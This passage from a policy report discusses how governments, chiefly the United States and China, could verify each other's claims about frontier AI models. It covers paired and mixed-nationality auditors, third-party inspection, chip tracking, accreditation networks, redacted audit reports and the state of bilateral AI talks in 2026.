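The article is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices, and does not cover frontier models as such. A European official who doubted an American declaration about a general-purpose model would do better to use the EU's own power to examine the model under Article 92. This power makes the EU less dependent on American audits than most governments are, at least for models on sale in Europe.

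### Mixed teams and paired auditors

A mixed-nationality audit team would be harder for any one government to silence. Washington could order an American auditor to keep quiet about a hidden training run, but it would have less power over a colleague who was about to fly home to Singapore. Nuclear inspections already use international staff, and an inspected country can object to particular inspectors. AI developers' governments would insist on the same right. They might use it too freely, because the auditors best able to find a hidden training run would also be the most capable of stealing from it.

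A rival would be more reassured by an auditor of its own, even one with restricted access, than by a well-equipped auditor it distrusts. In the earlier example, a clean report from the American auditor lowered the rival's doubt from 20 per cent to 16 per cent. Suppose the rival instead sends its own auditor, which it trusts completely but which can detect only half of all false declarations because of its restricted access. A clean report from this auditor would lower the rival's doubt to 11 per cent. If both auditors work separately and both report nothing, the doubt falls to about 9 per cent.

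That last figure depends on the two auditors missing different things. If the American government had hidden the run somewhere neither could look, the second report would add much less.

The rival's auditor might also invent problems to embarrass the company or slow it down. The two reports would then disagree, and nobody else could tell which was right. To reduce this risk, each auditor could seal its findings before seeing the other's, and both could then repeat any disputed test together. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since the early 1990s, though the two governments had already decided to establish friendly relations.

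### Each other's inspectors, or a third party?

States that distrust each other have two basic choices. They can inspect each other, or they can both rely on an outside body.

Each government would believe its own inspectors and could combine their findings with secret intelligence, which an outside body would struggle to do. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one way of checking compliance, but note that its results are hard for third parties to verify. A satellite image or an intercepted call might convince the government that collected it, but that government would be reluctant to show it to an international committee.

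Mutual inspection also gives each side some protection against abuse, since a government that steals from its rival's laboratory can expect the same in return. But it leaves out other countries, such as India and Britain, which would share the danger from an undeclared American or Chinese model and would have to rely on what the American or Chinese government told them.

An outside body could report to all governments at once and settle disagreements. It would have less reason to steal, though its employees would still be targets for recruitment. It would also need highly skilled staff and could end up depending on the American and Chinese experts it was supposed to be independent of.

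The better choice probably depends on the claim. A third party could check the test claim, because running an agreed test on a model doesn't require much knowledge of the company's secrets, and another team can repeat the test. To check the training-run claim, inspectors have to search for something a state may be hiding, and governments are unlikely to trust anyone but their own people to do that. If the United States ever vouched to China for the security of its model weights, a third party would have to check it.

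Equipment that both sides have examined could reduce the need to trust any auditor. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that would measure things like power use. Analysts would compare the results with what the data centre said it was doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of a declared job in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak. Neither idea is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round such devices until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of work.

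Some low-technology checks could begin sooner. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than look for secret buildings, partly because many small data centres may soon be able to train one model together.

Governments could also interview staff and protect those who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. But an American engineer who told a Chinese inspector about a hidden training run could go to prison, so an agreement would have to make such reports legal in both countries.

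### Why recognising an accreditor does not settle the matter

Accreditors already have a worldwide system for recognising each other's work. It used to have two parts, one run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the other by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over from both and began its own recognition arrangement, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Global ACI had 159 members after a meeting in October 2025, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. *Global ACI*, a page by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists the kinds of bodies it covers, including laboratories, inspectors,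 certifiers and firms that verify statements. An AI audit could fit one of these categories.

The main AI powers all take part in this network in some way:

- **Britain.** The national accreditor is a member, as UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network* confirms.
- **The United States.** At least one of its several accreditors signed from the start, according to International Accreditation Service's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026).
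- **China.** The national accreditor, CNAS, takes part in the Asia-Pacific group's arrangement, which now covers its work on greenhouse-gas standards, as Velyka reports in *China approves two international standards for greenhouse gas emissions*. The worldwide body recognises that group as its regional organisation, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.

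Hong Kong's accreditor, HKAS, says in its *FAQ / Information* that its recognition partners treat a report with its endorsement as having the same "technical validity" as one with their own. If a Chinese laboratory were accredited to run a biological-weapons test of AI models, an American accreditor could accept that the laboratory had competent staff and had run the test properly.

An accredited laboratory's report would not tell the American government whether somebody had switched the model. Under the international standard for testing laboratories, a report must state that its results relate only to the items tested. If a Chinese ministry had sent the laboratory a weaker model than the one in use, the report could be free of technical errors and still mislead its readers. Accreditors check that a laboratory is impartial, but they look mainly for commercial and financial pressure, and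 an assessor who visits every two years is unlikely to discover a secret order from an intelligence service.

Recognition works for toys and electric kettles because few governments have a reason to fake the test results, and the importing country can buy the product and test it again. Huawei's equipment had internationally recognised security certificates, but Britain still ordered operators to remove it. For AI, recognition could at least settle whether an auditor is competent to run a test, though the two governments might still disagree about which model it tested.

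### What a foreign reader would not see

A foreign government that distrusts an auditor's conclusion would want to read the evidence, and American law would keep most of it back. The four grounds for redaction in Illinois (trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security) could remove nearly everything a foreign reader would need to check the invented declaration:

| Claim | Evidence the reader needs | Likely reason for redaction | What would probably remain |
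|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run claim | How many chips the company has, where they are and what they did | Trade secrets, national security | A sentence saying that the auditor found no unreported run |
| Test claim | The questions, the model's answers and how hard the auditor tried to get dangerous ones | Public safety, trade secrets | The score, perhaps with its margin of error |
| Weights claim | Access logs, and how far a hired hacker got | Cybersecurity | A general opinion on the controls |

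All of these redactions could be justified, but a false declaration would produce much the same redacted report as a true one, so a rival could learn little from the report.

The FRONTIER Act would give foreign governments no right to the full audit reports that the Under Secretary of Commerce receives. Federal law also makes it a crime for American officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, so Congress would probably have to authorise sharing the reports with other governments.

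The United States could share full audit reports fairly easily with allies, who already exchange classified intelligence with it under security agreements. Congress could let the Under Secretary share a report with a listed country on condition that the country protected the contents and did not pass them to its own AI companies. Developers would reasonably object that an ally might pass them on anyway, because France and Britain have AI industries to promote.

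Congress might offer a rival government, at most, a reading room. Foreign officials would read an agreed part of the audit file in a secure building and question the auditor, but they could not take notes away. American inspectors had somewhat better terms when they read Chinese audit files in Hong Kong in 2022.

The auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day of signing. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that would change if anyone altered a single word. If the two governments later disputed the declaration and agreed to open the report, the rival could recalculate the code to confirm that it was reading the original. The fingerprint would not prove that the original was honest, but it would stop the American government from rewriting the file undetected after something went wrong.

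### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No published account of these agreements mentions any way for either country to check whether the other is complying.

The dialogue and the incident channel resulted from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, and describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

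The two governments published different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments are probably some way from agreeing on how to count the operations in a training run.

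Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to discussing audits. Exchanging testing practices would not let either country see the other's test results, much less repeat the tests.

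The meeting produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders thought no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), points out that neither side has explained how it will work.

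Even with full access, an inspector would find it very hard to check a promise that a weapons system will always ask an officer for approval. The system might ask in every exercise the inspector attended, and an engineer could remove that step in an afternoon. A claim about a large training run looks much easier to check, since such a run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

American officials have also ruled out some of the designs that would help. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An international body that certified countries would surely count as global governance, but paired auditors might not, because they require only an agreement between two governments.

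The United States could offer China greater access to chips in exchange for letting inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used American chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. But the United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Access may also be a weaker incentive than it seems, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are already allowed to buy.

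As a modest start, the United States and China could each test one of the other's released models with the same harmless questions and compare scores. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American evaluators could do their half without permission. Chinese evaluators would need an American company to give them supervised access. The exercise would show the two governments whether their experts can agree on a score, though it would reveal nothing about secret models.

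Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to define an "incident", and the definition should include the discovery that one government had given the other a false assurance.
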